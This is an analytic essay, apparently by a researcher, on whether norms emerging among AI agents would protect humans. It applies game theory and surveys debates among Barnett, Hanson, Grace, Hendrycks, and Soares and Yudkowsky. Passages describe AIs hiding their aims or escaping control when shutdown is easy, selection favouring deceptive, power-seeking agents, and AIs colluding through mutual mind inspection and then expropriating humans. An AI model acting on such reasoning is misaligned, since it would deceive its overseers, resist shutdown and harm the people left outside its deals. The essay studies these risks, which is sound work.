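# Whether norms that emerge among AI agents would protect outsiders

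## The question and the game theory it needs

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over several steps. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually chooses each step, and the agent often has tools and a memory. Agents increasingly deal with other agents. A buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent, coding agents divide the work on a project, and scheduling agents from two delivery companies agree on where their vans will hand over parcels. Many such dealings produce regular ways of behaving that no engineer wrote down, such as who makes the first offer or what counts as breaking a deal.

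Many rules in human societies have the same origin, and they have a mixed record of protecting people who had no part in making them. If AI agents adapt mostly to one another, whose interests will shape the resulting rules, and would those rules protect anyone outside the exchange, especially humans?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the question precise enough to analyze. Its evolutionary branch began as a tool for biologists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the "evolution" can equally be a change in beliefs and habits.

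### Conventions, norms and the people outside them

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party wants to follow as long as the others do. Driving on the right is the usual example: hardly anyone needs police to make them do it, and driving on the left would have served as well. Most later writers start from the analysis that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on convention. Take a population P whose members keep meeting the same situation. For Lewis, a regularity in their behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone prefers general conformity provided that almost all do conform, and some rival regularity could have had the same hold on them. (Lewis also asks for roughly similar preferences and for common knowledge of all this. Critics have attacked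 the common-knowledge condition, and the argument about AI agents can do without it.)

Each "everyone" in that definition means everyone in P. A regularity can therefore be a convention even if it badly harms people outside P. David Hume, whose account Lewis built on, gave the example of two men in a boat who fall into the same stroke without any explicit agreement. Their shared stroke would work just as well for them if their wake swamped a swimmer.

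A social norm is a pattern of behaviour backed by shared expectations about what one ought to do, and often by sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform because they believe that enough of the relevant group conforms, and that enough of it expects them to conform and may punish them if they don't. Such norms matter when self-interest favours breaking them, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes what the players want, so that each prefers to cooperate if the other does. Lewis thought that conventions also tend to become norms, since someone who breaks one disappoints the others, who respond with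 reproach or distrust.

The sociologist James Coleman held that norms emerge where one party's activity has side effects on others, and that sanctions then control the activity. This theory offers some hope for outsiders, since the harms at issue are side effects of this kind. But somebody has to apply the sanctions, and it is hard to see why a norm would appear if the harm doesn't affect anyone who applies them. Neighbours may well establish a norm of quiet by shunning a noisy household, because they hear the noise themselves. Many harmful or inefficient norms also persist, including discriminatory ones, according to the same encyclopedia entry. A price-fixing ring, for instance, has a cooperative norm, which its members enforce by punishing anyone who undercuts the agreed price, and buyers pay more as a result.

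Economists call such side effects externalities. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes them as the effects that decisions to consume, produce and invest have on people not directly involved in the transactions. The narrower sense that matters for norms is the third-party externality, a gain or loss that two parties' behaviour causes for someone who made no choice in the matter.

An insider to a norm is an agent whose choices and payoffs drive how the norm changes. An outsider is anyone whom the norm affects but whose payoff has little or no effect on how it changes. Humans and AI systems can each be either. A customer may be an insider to her agent's bargaining habits if the agent is scored on her satisfaction, and a weaker AI system may be an outsider to the routines of stronger ones.

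Some outsiders are bystanders who have no move at all, such as the swimmer or a resident of the street where the vans meet. Others have a move that carries little weight. A freelancer who bargains with a large platform's agent can refuse an offer, but refusing may cost her a month's rent and the platform almost nothing. A model of how the insiders' behaviour changes can omit the bystander's payoff. It must include the freelancer's, because she too learns from her payoffs and adjusts, though she may learn to settle for little.

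### A game with a bystander

*Coordination with third-party externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2015) introduces a small laboratory game that isolates the outsider's position. Two insiders each choose H or L without talking first. The outsider makes no decision but receives a payoff that depends on the insiders' choices. Each cell below gives the payoffs of insider 1, insider 2 and the outsider, in that order.

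| | Insider 2 chooses H | Insider 2 chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider 1 chooses H** | 7, 7, *z* | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Insider 1 chooses L** | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 4 |

The experimenter can vary *z*. In a follow-up experiment, *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, Bradley (2015) set it at −6. For the delivery agents, H could be a handover in a residential street, which is quick for both companies but miserable for the residents, and L could be a handover at a depot further out. If one van goes to the street and the other to the depot, no parcels change hands and everyone gets nothing.

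Both matches are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither insider can gain by changing her choice alone. An insider earns 7 if both play H and 5 if both play L. If she alone switches from either match, she earns 0. Either match would therefore persist once established, so either could be the convention.

When *z* is −6, moving from L to H raises each insider's payoff by 2 and lowers the outsider's by 10. The three payoffs total 14 under L and 8 under H. If the outsider's payoff is left out, H is the better convention, and many of Bland and Nikiforakis's human subjects appeared to leave it out, even when the harm was large.

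### How a population settles on one convention

Now suppose that there are thousands of insiders who meet in random pairs, some in the habit of playing H and the rest L. The standard model of what happens next is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. A strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

*dx/dt* = *x* (*F* − *A*)

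Here *x* is the share of agents playing H, *F* is the average payoff of those agents, and *A* is the average payoff of the whole population. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes.

An agent playing H meets another H with probability *x*, so it earns 7*x* on average. An agent playing L earns 5(1 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 5/12, or about 42%. If half the agents start with H, they average 3.5 against 2.5 for the others, and H spreads until everyone plays it. If only 30% start with H, they average 2.1 against 3.5, and H dies out. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population ends up at that convention. H's basin is every starting share of H above 5/12, and L's is every share below that. In a game like this, having the larger basin also makes H risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better bet when an agent is unsure what the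 other will do. It also makes H stochastically stable, meaning that if agents occasionally deviate at random, the population spends almost all its time at H in the long run.

The outsider's payoff, *z*, does not affect the boundary between the basins, because it is part of neither *F* nor *A*. The boundary stays at 5/12 whether *z* is −6 or −6,000.

The outsider's payoff can be put back in by counting it in each insider's success at some weight *w*. With *z* at −6, a match on H is then worth 7 − 6*w* and a match on L is worth 5 + 4*w*. At a weight of one fifth, the two matches are worth the same and the boundary moves to one half. At full weight, where the outsider counts as much as the insider, a match on H is worth 1 and a match on L is worth 9, so H needs a starting share above 90% to win. H is still an equilibrium, though, because an agent that switches to L alone gets a mismatch, which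 is worth nothing. A population that settled on H before anyone gave the outsider any weight would stay at H, so the outcome for the outsider depends on both her weight and where the population stood when she was first given it.

None of this requires genes, because imitation is enough, as Karl Schlag showed in 1998 (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his model, each agent compares its last payoff with that of one other agent picked at random. If the other agent earned more, the first copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The model has limits that matter for AI. It assumes a large population that mixes freely, and results can change when agents deal only with their neighbours. Imitation also cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is using, so if no agent plays L, none will learn to.

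### What plays the part of evolution among AI agents

Several processes could do for AI agents what copying does in Schlag's result. Each has its own version of *F*, and anyone whose welfare is included in *F* is an insider.

The quickest way is to copy what worked within a session. An agent that keeps a record of its dealings, or reads advice from other agents, can repeat a successful move with no change to the underlying model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, lists this kind of learning from context as one route to rapid change in behaviour, along with the evolution of prompts (the written instructions an agent works from). It also describes an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which newcomers to a repeated cooperation game inherited the strategies of successful predecessors. Populations of Claude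 agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time over the generations, while GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, so the choice of model clearly mattered a good deal. But success meant success in the game for the agents playing it, and the same will generally be true of copying within a session. A human's verdict will affect what agents copy only if it is part of what they see as having worked.

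Retraining on past interactions is slower and changes a model more deeply. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a popular version of this method that compares each answer's score with the average of its group, and finds that it follows an equation of the replicator type. The "population" in this case is the range of answers that one model might give. The direction of change depends on the rate at which the grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If the difference is positive, bad answers die out, and grading errors mostly just slow this down. If it is negative, bad answers spread until they dominate. Training runs with a small model on Python programming tasks, using deliberately corrupted grading,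 switched from learning to unlearning at the boundary the theory predicted.

So retraining favors whatever the grader rewards. If the grader records only whether two agents closed a deal, the bystander's weight, *w*, is zero. If it marks down deals that hurt her, her weight is positive even though she never made a move, and a developer can set *w*. Likewise, a grader that passes harmful deals more readily than harmless ones would make harmful deals more common, whatever its designers intended.

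People also decide which agents stay in use. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe humans as selecting among AI systems by training them on human feedback and by favouring some models over others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds regulators, whose choices also affect which models people use, ban or copy. This seems to make humans the ultimate insiders, since agents that displease them should not last.

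*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) suggests how far to trust that. In its experiment, populations of twenty agents, all running the same model with different prompts, did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for pay. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. In one version, agents paid a heavy fine for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, errors carried no fine but agents paid for every token (roughly, a word fragment) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Writing out the working helps to get the sum right but uses tokens, so selection for using fewer tokens also lowered accuracy, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. No agent knew the payment rule, so none was scheming. In a control version, where chance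 alone decided which agents left, accuracy if anything drifted upwards.

The agents never dealt with one another, so this is evidence about selection and only weak evidence about norms. But the customer in the second market paid for every answer, and by the end nine in ten were wrong. She was an outsider on accuracy because her payments didn't depend on it. Humans who choose among real agents will probably also be insiders only on the things they check and pay for.

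Researchers disagree about how much control human choice provides. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued early on that competitive pressure will lead corporations and militaries to favour agents that automate human roles, deceive and gain power. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of "evolvable AI", and Maarten Boudry replied that such systems are "domesticated, not feral". The comparison with domestication is useful because a breeder can change a herd quickly, and a developer can change agents even faster, since a few models are likely to power a great many of them. One update could move a whole population across the 5/12 line in a day, in either direction, whereas imitation would move it gradually and might never get it across.

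But breeders select for what they want. If both delivery companies are pleased with agents that meet in the residential street, they will keep those agents, and so will their customers, who get their parcels sooner. These people are all human and have a say in which agents survive, but the residents have none unless they complain to someone who can ban the practice.

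## The case that the norms would cover humans

A norm can protect people who had no say in it. A shopkeeper who fears thieves wants courts that punish theft, and those courts also protect her neighbour's savings, even if she doesn't care about her neighbour. The hopeful view of AI norms is that AI agents will likewise want secure property, reliable contracts and peace for their own purposes, and that the rules that provide these will also cover humans.

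### Why an AI with alien aims might keep the law

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) describes an AI that wants only paperclips. If it can own nothing and its controllers can shut it down at will, it has good reason to hide its aims or try to escape. With the right to own property and sign contracts, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. Theft or fraud might get it caught and deactivated, after which it would make no paperclips, so trade is the better plan for an AI of roughly human ability. Barnett accepts that this argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but he expects few agents to be like that.

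The plan depends on legal rights that AIs do not have. Harsimony (2026), in *Personhood for digital minds is good*, would give AIs the right to trade and make them liable for harm, much as the law treats corporations, and would leave votes for later. Others worry that legal rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, list Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among them. They reply that US law would still allow a reversible suspension, in which the system is stored and can be restarted. An AI in Barnett's scenario could then face something like arrest, which is roughly what his argument requires.

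Fear of punishment deters AIs only while somebody is strong enough to punish them. It is harder to argue that the norms would cover humans once AIs do nearly all the work and could take what humans own at little risk.

### Growing old among stronger agents

In other exchanges, Barnett has distinguished theft by a single agent from expropriation of the weak by the strong as a group. The law punishes individual theft, and even selfish agents have reason to support the law. When the strong act as a group, nobody is left to punish them, so here he relies on a general norm against expropriation. He argues that AIs will not want a norm that permits it, because newer models will outclass them and could then seize their wealth. In Barnett's words, "today's AIs could one day find themselves in a similar position" to humans. He draws a comparison with elderly people, whom the young could easily rob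 but mostly don't.

The delivery game from the previous section shows roughly how strong this expectation has to be. Suppose an agent expects to spend a share *q* of its life in the outsider's place, where it gets −6 if the convention is H and 4 if it is L. Its expected average payoff is 7(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 7 − 13*q*, under H and 5(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, or 5 − *q*, under L. The agent therefore prefers L once *q* is above one sixth. This threshold falls as the harm to the outsider grows. If the outsider got −60 under H, an agent would prefer L once *q* was above about 3%.

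One critic objected that a norm gives a rational agent no reason to abstain from stealing, because a single AI's theft hardly affects whether the norm survives. If an AI can get away with stealing from older agents, it may as well do so before the others do. Barnett answered that the critic had confused individual theft with mass expropriation. A lone thief is subject to the law, and no lone agent could carry out a mass expropriation. The group would have to act together, so the outcome depends on which rule most of its members would want.

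That answer works against the critic's objection as stated, which assumed a thief who escapes the law. But it makes protection depend on what the group wants, and the group may stop expecting to be weak. Another participant argued that AIs will at some point learn to build successors that reliably serve them, or will upgrade themselves. After that, no generation would need to fear the next, and the last to worry about expropriation would be humans or the first powerful AIs. Barnett thinks alignment will always be imperfect, so some of the fear will remain. In the game, though, the fear has to exceed a threshold, which depends on how much the strong could gain and how badly the weak would suffer.

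Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett under the 2024 post, doubts that human norms are any guide to the norms of AIs. He argues that most people badly want to fit in, so they rarely even consider clever ways to cheat, and they will punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Perhaps 1% of people lack that drive. A society where 99% lacked it would have to worry about corrupt police, judges and soldiers much more than ours does.

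Barnett replies that much of this behaviour is learned. People adopted property rights, contract law and banks because these helped people with different aims deal with one another, and personal respect for the rules came afterwards. AIs that face the same problems should find the same solutions. Byrnes answers that the content of norms may be learned but the urge to follow them is innate. For agents without that urge, he would drop the word "norm" and ask which rules somebody can uphold by force, including against the enforcers themselves and against a broad coalition whose members would all gain by changing the rules.

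Barnett is right that usefulness explains why strangers with little in common came to respect each other's contracts, but it doesn't explain whom the rules cover. Property law was very useful to slaveholders, and it counted the people they enslaved as property. A rule that spreads because it helps the parties to it will protect those parties, and the question is whether humans will remain among them.

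The norm Barnett describes also leaves an important gap for bystanders, because it forbids taking, while the residents in the delivery example suffer from a side effect. He does consider a similar case, in which people clearing a forest destroy wild animals' homes, mostly because sparing the animals would be costly. He thinks humans would fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate and organize, because AIs may develop norms against harming less capable agents, and because humans may enhance their own abilities. The ability to negotiate is the strongest of these grounds, but it helps only if the AIs have some reason to listen.

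### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument around 2010. In *Prefer law to values*, he argues that if you had to move to another country, you would care much more about whether you could prosper there and whether theft and violence were under control than about the inhabitants' values. A retiree with few skills left to sell would care even more that the locals respected property. Hanson thinks humans will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable. People's savings should buy them a comfortable place, "if not central", in a very rich world, as long as the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves.

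Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that humans could realistically live at peace with robots whose values they don't share, because trade, contracts and treaties already let people do so with foreigners. Each side only has to know what behaviour to expect from the other and be able to translate what it says. Hanson agrees that robots' values matter, but he thinks worrying about them distracts from more useful work. He would have humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and he would minimize formal differences in how institutions treat them.

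One reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, points out that an AI that wanted humans to get what they want would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. This is surely true, but it doesn't weaken his case much if nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably.

Hanson's own comparison with horses is more troubling. When cars replaced horses, he notes, most horses could no longer earn their keep. He expects humans to avoid that fate because modest savings and secure property rights could support their descendants. But many people have no savings. Shared law on its own protects what people have, so someone with no property and no buyers for her labour would also need the law to include a pension, and the AIs would have to keep paying it.

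Hanson also spends little time on why the robots would keep enforcing the law once they no longer needed humans. Katja Grace tries to explain this in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two things keep even unkind members to the promise. Anyone who wants to plunder a minority must recruit a majority, weighted by power, before someone reports the plot. And a member who joins a successful raid ends up in a smaller group that has a record of raiding minorities and may well target her next.

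Grace then shows how both could fail. If an obvious line divides society, everyone can guess which side the others will take, so the plotters hardly need to coordinate. A raid across such a line also looks like a special case, so the remaining members have less reason to fear another. The line between humans and AIs is about as obvious as a line can be. Grace therefore hopes a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures will blur it, and thinks it would be terrible to start with separate laws for each group. Current law already separates them, treating humans as persons and AIs as property. Harsimony's proposal would narrow the difference, but AIs would still have a separate legal status because they could trade but not vote.

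Grace's argument is more careful than Hanson's, and its conclusion is less comforting. Law could protect humans even if no AI cared about them, but the protection would be weakest at the boundary between AI agents and outsiders. It can also erode gradually. Grace remarks that majorities often take from minorities under the guise of justice, and a series of new fees or narrower rights could do this without anyone ever having to decide to abandon the law.

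### Selection for cooperation

The arguments so far assume agents who think ahead about their own position. An evolutionary version needs only that cooperative agents do better than others, whatever they are thinking. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026; first posted in 2024) applies this version to advanced AI. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that alien civilizations seem likely, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. Vallstrom suggests that old civilizations, and the superhuman AIs that replace them, become too cooperative and too easily satisfied to fill the galaxy.

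Vallstrom begins with two pairs of foragers. In each pair, one forager finds plenty and the other finds nothing. In the first pair, the lucky one shares, and both live. In the second, the lucky one keeps everything, and the other dies. When the luck later turns, the forager who shared gets help from the partner she saved, while the hoarder has nobody left to help her and dies too.

An agent with plenty loses little by sharing in this story, because a large haul is worth little more than a sufficient one. Vallstrom defines a function as having diminishing returns if it eventually grows no faster than any root of *x*, however small the root. The logarithm meets this definition. Suppose the benefit of owning *x* units is ln *x*, and an agent with 1,000 units gives one to an agent that has one. The giver loses ln(1000/999), about 0.001, and the receiver gains ln 2, about 0.69, which is nearly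 700 times as much. So even a small chance of a returned favour could make the gift worthwhile.

Whether AIs would have diminishing returns like these depends on what they want. If Barnett's paperclip maker values the millionth clip as much as the first, its returns don't diminish, and a gift of a given size is as great a loss to it when it is rich as when it is poor. Vallstrom's supporting evidence is mostly about humans. For example, richer people returned misdelivered money more often than poorer ones, and people who divide a sum with someone who cannot refuse give away a smaller share as the sum grows. Vallstrom takes this to mean that a given sum matters less to the wealthy, so they can afford to be fair. This is reasonable evidence about people, but much of the behavior may come from human psychology that an AI need not share.

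Vallstrom also simulated the evolution of fairness. Agents first split a sum under diminishing returns, then the most cooperative ones got the best available partners for a second round. Offers rose to about half, and to more than half in versions where a good partner added to the proposer's gains. Generosity benefited agents because it attracted partners. But every agent in the simulation belonged to the population under selection, so the result shows that insiders can come to treat each other fairly. It has no bearing on anyone who is never a candidate for partnership.

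Humans might well be in that position. Vallstrom thinks superhuman AIs would get "more or less no benefit" from contacting us, and that they would probably help when helping required little of them and another such AI or old civilization asked. Vallstrom adds that few people would blame them for not having saved the Neanderthals. The peaceful neglect forecast here may be good enough for a species several light years away, but AIs built on Earth will use the same land, water and electricity as humans, so neglect could do a lot of harm. The evidence from astronomy is also weak, because the sky would look just as quiet if nobody else existed.

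Vallstrom draws on a wider theory, which the researcher Oliver Scott Curry calls "morality as cooperation". According to this theory, people judge an act good or bad largely by whether acts of that kind helped their group work together. For instance, most societies condemn killing a fellow member, but many have praised killing an enemy in war. Some writers hope AI agents could acquire a morality the same way, by having to live with one another and with humans.

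Those who apply the theory to AI concede that it can fail if the agents split into groups that deal mainly among themselves. Cooperation benefits parties who meet often and need each other. AI agents can exchange information far faster than humans and need different things, so they may come to do most of their business with each other. Humans would then be a separate group and perhaps a competitor for resources. Trade between the groups would delay this, as trade has helped keep the peace between France and Germany, but its effect would weaken as the human share of the economy fell. The theory also can't determine whether including humans would be better "for the group", because the answer depends on which group one means.

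### What has to be true

The view needs three assumptions, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. **Powerful agents expect to be weak one day, and care about it.** An agent that runs for one task and owns nothing has no old age to protect. Long-lived AIs with savings might, unless they can upgrade themselves or control their successors.
2. **The rule they settle on is general.** It has to protect whoever happens to be weak. Human rules for the old are often narrower than that: voters support pensions in their own country, where they expect to grow old, and rarely pay for pensioners abroad.
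3. **Breaking the rule toward humans counts as breaking it.** An AI that sees humans lose their property has to conclude that it could be next, which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky deny. If it sees the humans' case as different from its own, the *q* in the game is zero for the humans' place, however much the AI fears old age.

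## The case that the norms would cover only those who can reciprocate or retaliate

David Hume considered a similar case in his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

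This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. Property rules are useful when goods are scarce and people are neither wholly generous nor wholly vicious. Nobody needs them for air, which is plentiful, and shipwrecked people do no wrong by grabbing whatever floats. Rules that protected the helpless from the strong would be useless to the strong, so Hume expected none to form. The creatures are outsiders in the strict sense because, as Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment*, they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they are neither parties to the conventions around them nor beneficiaries.

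Hume thought this plainly described the relation between humans and animals. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves equally far above American Indians and had treated them without justice or even humanity. So a group may lose protection because others believe it is powerless, even if it is not.

The political philosopher Brian Barry did not accept Hume's account as a theory of what justice requires, but in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989) he argued that it predicts rather well when moral constraints will actually work. His examples are victors enslaving and killing the defeated, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and the human treatment of other species. These cases show that the powerless often get no protection, but Barry doesn't compare them with cases where the strong held back, so we can't tell from them how often the powerless do better.

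### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, his agents need not care about one another, but they repeatedly face prisoner's dilemmas, where everyone loses if everyone cheats. They do better if each becomes disposed to keep agreements with others disposed to do the same.

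To settle the terms, Gauthier measures each party's concession as the share of her possible gain that she gives up, and picks the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose two parties have 10 units to divide, and each could at best get all 10. If they split them 8 to 2, the party who gets 2 concedes 80%. An even split lowers the largest concession to 50%, the minimum possible, so they should choose that.

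These terms are fair to the people in the bargain. But according to the encyclopedia, a party can join only if it can add to what cooperation produces, or at least threaten it. If a third person joins who can do neither, there are still only 10 units, and whatever she receives comes out of the others' shares, so they would rather leave her out. Gauthier also forbids people to bring into the bargain anything they gained by worsening one another's position, but this rule applies only among people who mean to cooperate, and nobody has a selfish reason to cooperate with her.

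Eggers points out in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism* that for Gauthier the agreement is purely hypothetical, so it doesn't exclude a being merely because that being cannot expressly consent. By the same reasoning, norms among AIs could still cover a human who was too slow to follow their negotiation, provided the AIs gained something by covering her.

Self-interest gives the strong a reason to spare a weaker party only if *b* + *r* is greater than *g*, where *b* is what they gain from her willing cooperation, *r* is the damage she would do in response to mistreatment, and *g* is what they would gain by taking what she has. Damage she would do however they treated her doesn't count towards *r*, because it gives them no reason to spare her.

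The word "willing" matters too, because the strong can often extract work by force. The philosopher Carole Pateman has argued that men kept up a tacit agreement to dominate women, and Charles Mills has argued that white people kept up one to dominate people who weren't white, although the people excluded could contribute. Contractarians can answer that such arrangements are irrational because they waste the gains from free cooperation. But the arrangements lasted for centuries, so being useful to AIs would not guarantee humans a place in the bargain.

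Several philosophers have tried to show that such norms would also cover the weak. Lawrence Becker proposed that people would agree to insure one another against disability, since anyone might need the help. Like Barnett's argument from old age, this gives people who don't expect to need help little reason to protect the weak.

Andrew Cohen's proposal relies on people's concern for others rather than fear for themselves. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she also grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. Jane then has a duty to Rosko himself, though he offers her nothing and can't threaten her. Cohen concludes in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals, though it may give some beings more standing than others. Critics reply that Rosko's safety depends on what Bob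 happens to care about, and that Bob may give it up if it conflicts with his other interests.

Humans could be in Rosko's position if even one powerful AI insisted on their safety as a condition of doing business. If the other AIs stood to gain 10 from dealing with this protector and 3 from robbing humans, they would accept the condition. But the protector would have to be willing to give up its own share of the business, so it would need to care a lot about humans.

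### Two AIs and a hen

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think humans would have almost nothing to offer superhuman AIs and almost no way to hurt them. They discuss the consequences in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not sure there would be a society of AIs, since one AI might dominate the rest, or several might merge or build a joint successor. But they consider the case where such a society exists and its members want secure property.

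Two AIs can agree on what each of them owns, and that neither will touch the other's property without a trade, without also agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Soares and Yudkowsky think other AIs would be unlikely to consider an AI a thief and refuse to deal with it because it robbed humans, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

The comparison with hens works because everyone knows that honest farmers take eggs. Suppose that one AI in ten would rob other AIs, and that these AIs always rob humans too. If all the trustworthy AIs also rob humans, then an observer who sees an AI rob a human should still put the chance that it would rob other AIs at 10%. If only one in twenty of the trustworthy AIs robs humans, the chance rises to about 69%. Robbing humans would therefore ruin an AI's reputation if the practice were rare, but not if it were universal,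 as the hen comparison assumes it already is.

But AIs may not need to rely on reputation. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether they would cheat. If that proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or two of them could oversee the construction of a third that both trusted. Humans couldn't join such deals, because they couldn't propose a trustworthy design or tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

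Inspection would seriously weaken the hopeful view. An AI that can inspect its partners directly has much less need to treat their robbing humans as a warning about them. A jointly built successor would also ease the fear of future AIs that Barnett relies on.

There are reasons to doubt this forecast, though. Rival AIs may not want to let each other inspect their minds, since an inspector could also learn their secrets and the worst terms they would accept. Human developers start with far better access than a rival AI would have, because they hold complete copies of their models and can test them as often as they like. But they don't understand the models well enough to interpret what they find. AI tools may help with that, if people can trust the tools.

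Soares and Yudkowsky also ask what would happen in a city whose laws gave real mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when the humans there would take over, but they are confident that the mice would end up with little or no power. Some owners do keep property they could never defend. An infant can inherit an estate and keep it, because other owners want inheritance law to be reliable and the courts enforce it. Barnett in effect expects humans to be protected in the same way. The mice would have no such allies, because no human's property depends on the mice keeping theirs.

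### Why evolved altruism might not reach humans

Hendrycks comes to a similar conclusion by reasoning from evolution. He argues that most of the mechanisms that produce altruism would lead AIs to help one another but not humans, even though selection has produced vampire bats that feed hungry members of their group and people who often help strangers at their own expense.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who may later return the favour. The helper can expect to gain if the value of the returned favour, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the value of what they give up to help. Hendrycks argues that once AIs are far more capable than people, human favours will be worth too little to them to meet this condition. For the same reason, humans often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

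He extends this argument to indirect reciprocity, where helping others earns a good reputation that third parties reward. The argument is less convincing here, because whoever receives the help doesn't need to offer anything in return. The reward comes from someone else, as when a company gains customers by giving to a children's hospital. Norms could therefore protect humans who are too weak to reciprocate or retaliate, if other AIs would think better of an AI that treated humans well.

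Kin selection favours help to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. A gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a helper who loses one unit must bring the sibling more than two. Two copies of the same AI model are as closely related as possible. Saving a human does nothing to spread the model's information, so relatedness is zero and no benefit to the human is large enough for kin selection to favour the help. Hendrycks notes that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows.

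Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but it would favour cooperation with humans only if mixed groups of humans and AIs outcompeted groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks sees no reason to expect that unless the humans contribute something. Competition between groups can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but can be vicious to outsiders.

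More intelligent agents might also be more moral. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how people gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and AIs might extend it further. Hendrycks replies that this would keep humans safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might decide to replace humans with AIs that need less space and energy. An AI that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would refuse to kill people or lie to them, but might not care whether they lived well. John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of society as if we didn't know our place in it, but Hendrycks observes that people who try this rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow.

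Hume also noticed that norms had come to cover more and more people, and he explained the change by its usefulness. Families found it convenient to join into societies, and societies found it convenient to deal with one another. If he was right, norms will not extend to those who have nothing to exchange.

Hendrycks doesn't think exclusion is inevitable. He sees more promise in safeguards that people would have to build, such as better training incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and a coalition of AIs that would stop any one agent from seizing control. But he warns that AIs able to unite against a dangerous AI could also unite against humans.

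### Who has leverage now

Today, humans own the hardware, decide which models to run and can switch them off, so *b* and *r* in the inequality are both large. The argument from powerlessness therefore describes a possible future, and it includes no estimate of when that future would arrive.

Hendrycks explains how the leverage could shrink. A company will be quicker to shut down an AI that is easy to switch off than one built into its daily operations, which would be expensive to switch off. If many companies do the same, most of the AIs left running will be hard to remove, even if none of them tried to become so.

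Some people also have less leverage than others. The residents in the delivery example have none, so the agents have a selfish reason to spare them only if someone else, such as the city, will retaliate on their behalf. If nobody will, Hume's theory predicts that the agents' norms will ignore the residents. This could happen long before AIs are powerful enough to ignore humans in general.

### The animals people protect anyway

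Laws do protect some animals that can neither trade nor fight back. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that these laws are very limited and reflect human "values and taste". Barry's observations partly support this reply. He says that sympathy for animals varies greatly between times and places, and that people feel it mainly for pets and similar animals. Most of the suffering people cause animals is a by-product of making money or doing research.

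Still, "taste" is a weak word for some of this. Barry knew several philosophers who became vegetarians after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. An argument had persuaded them to give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay them.

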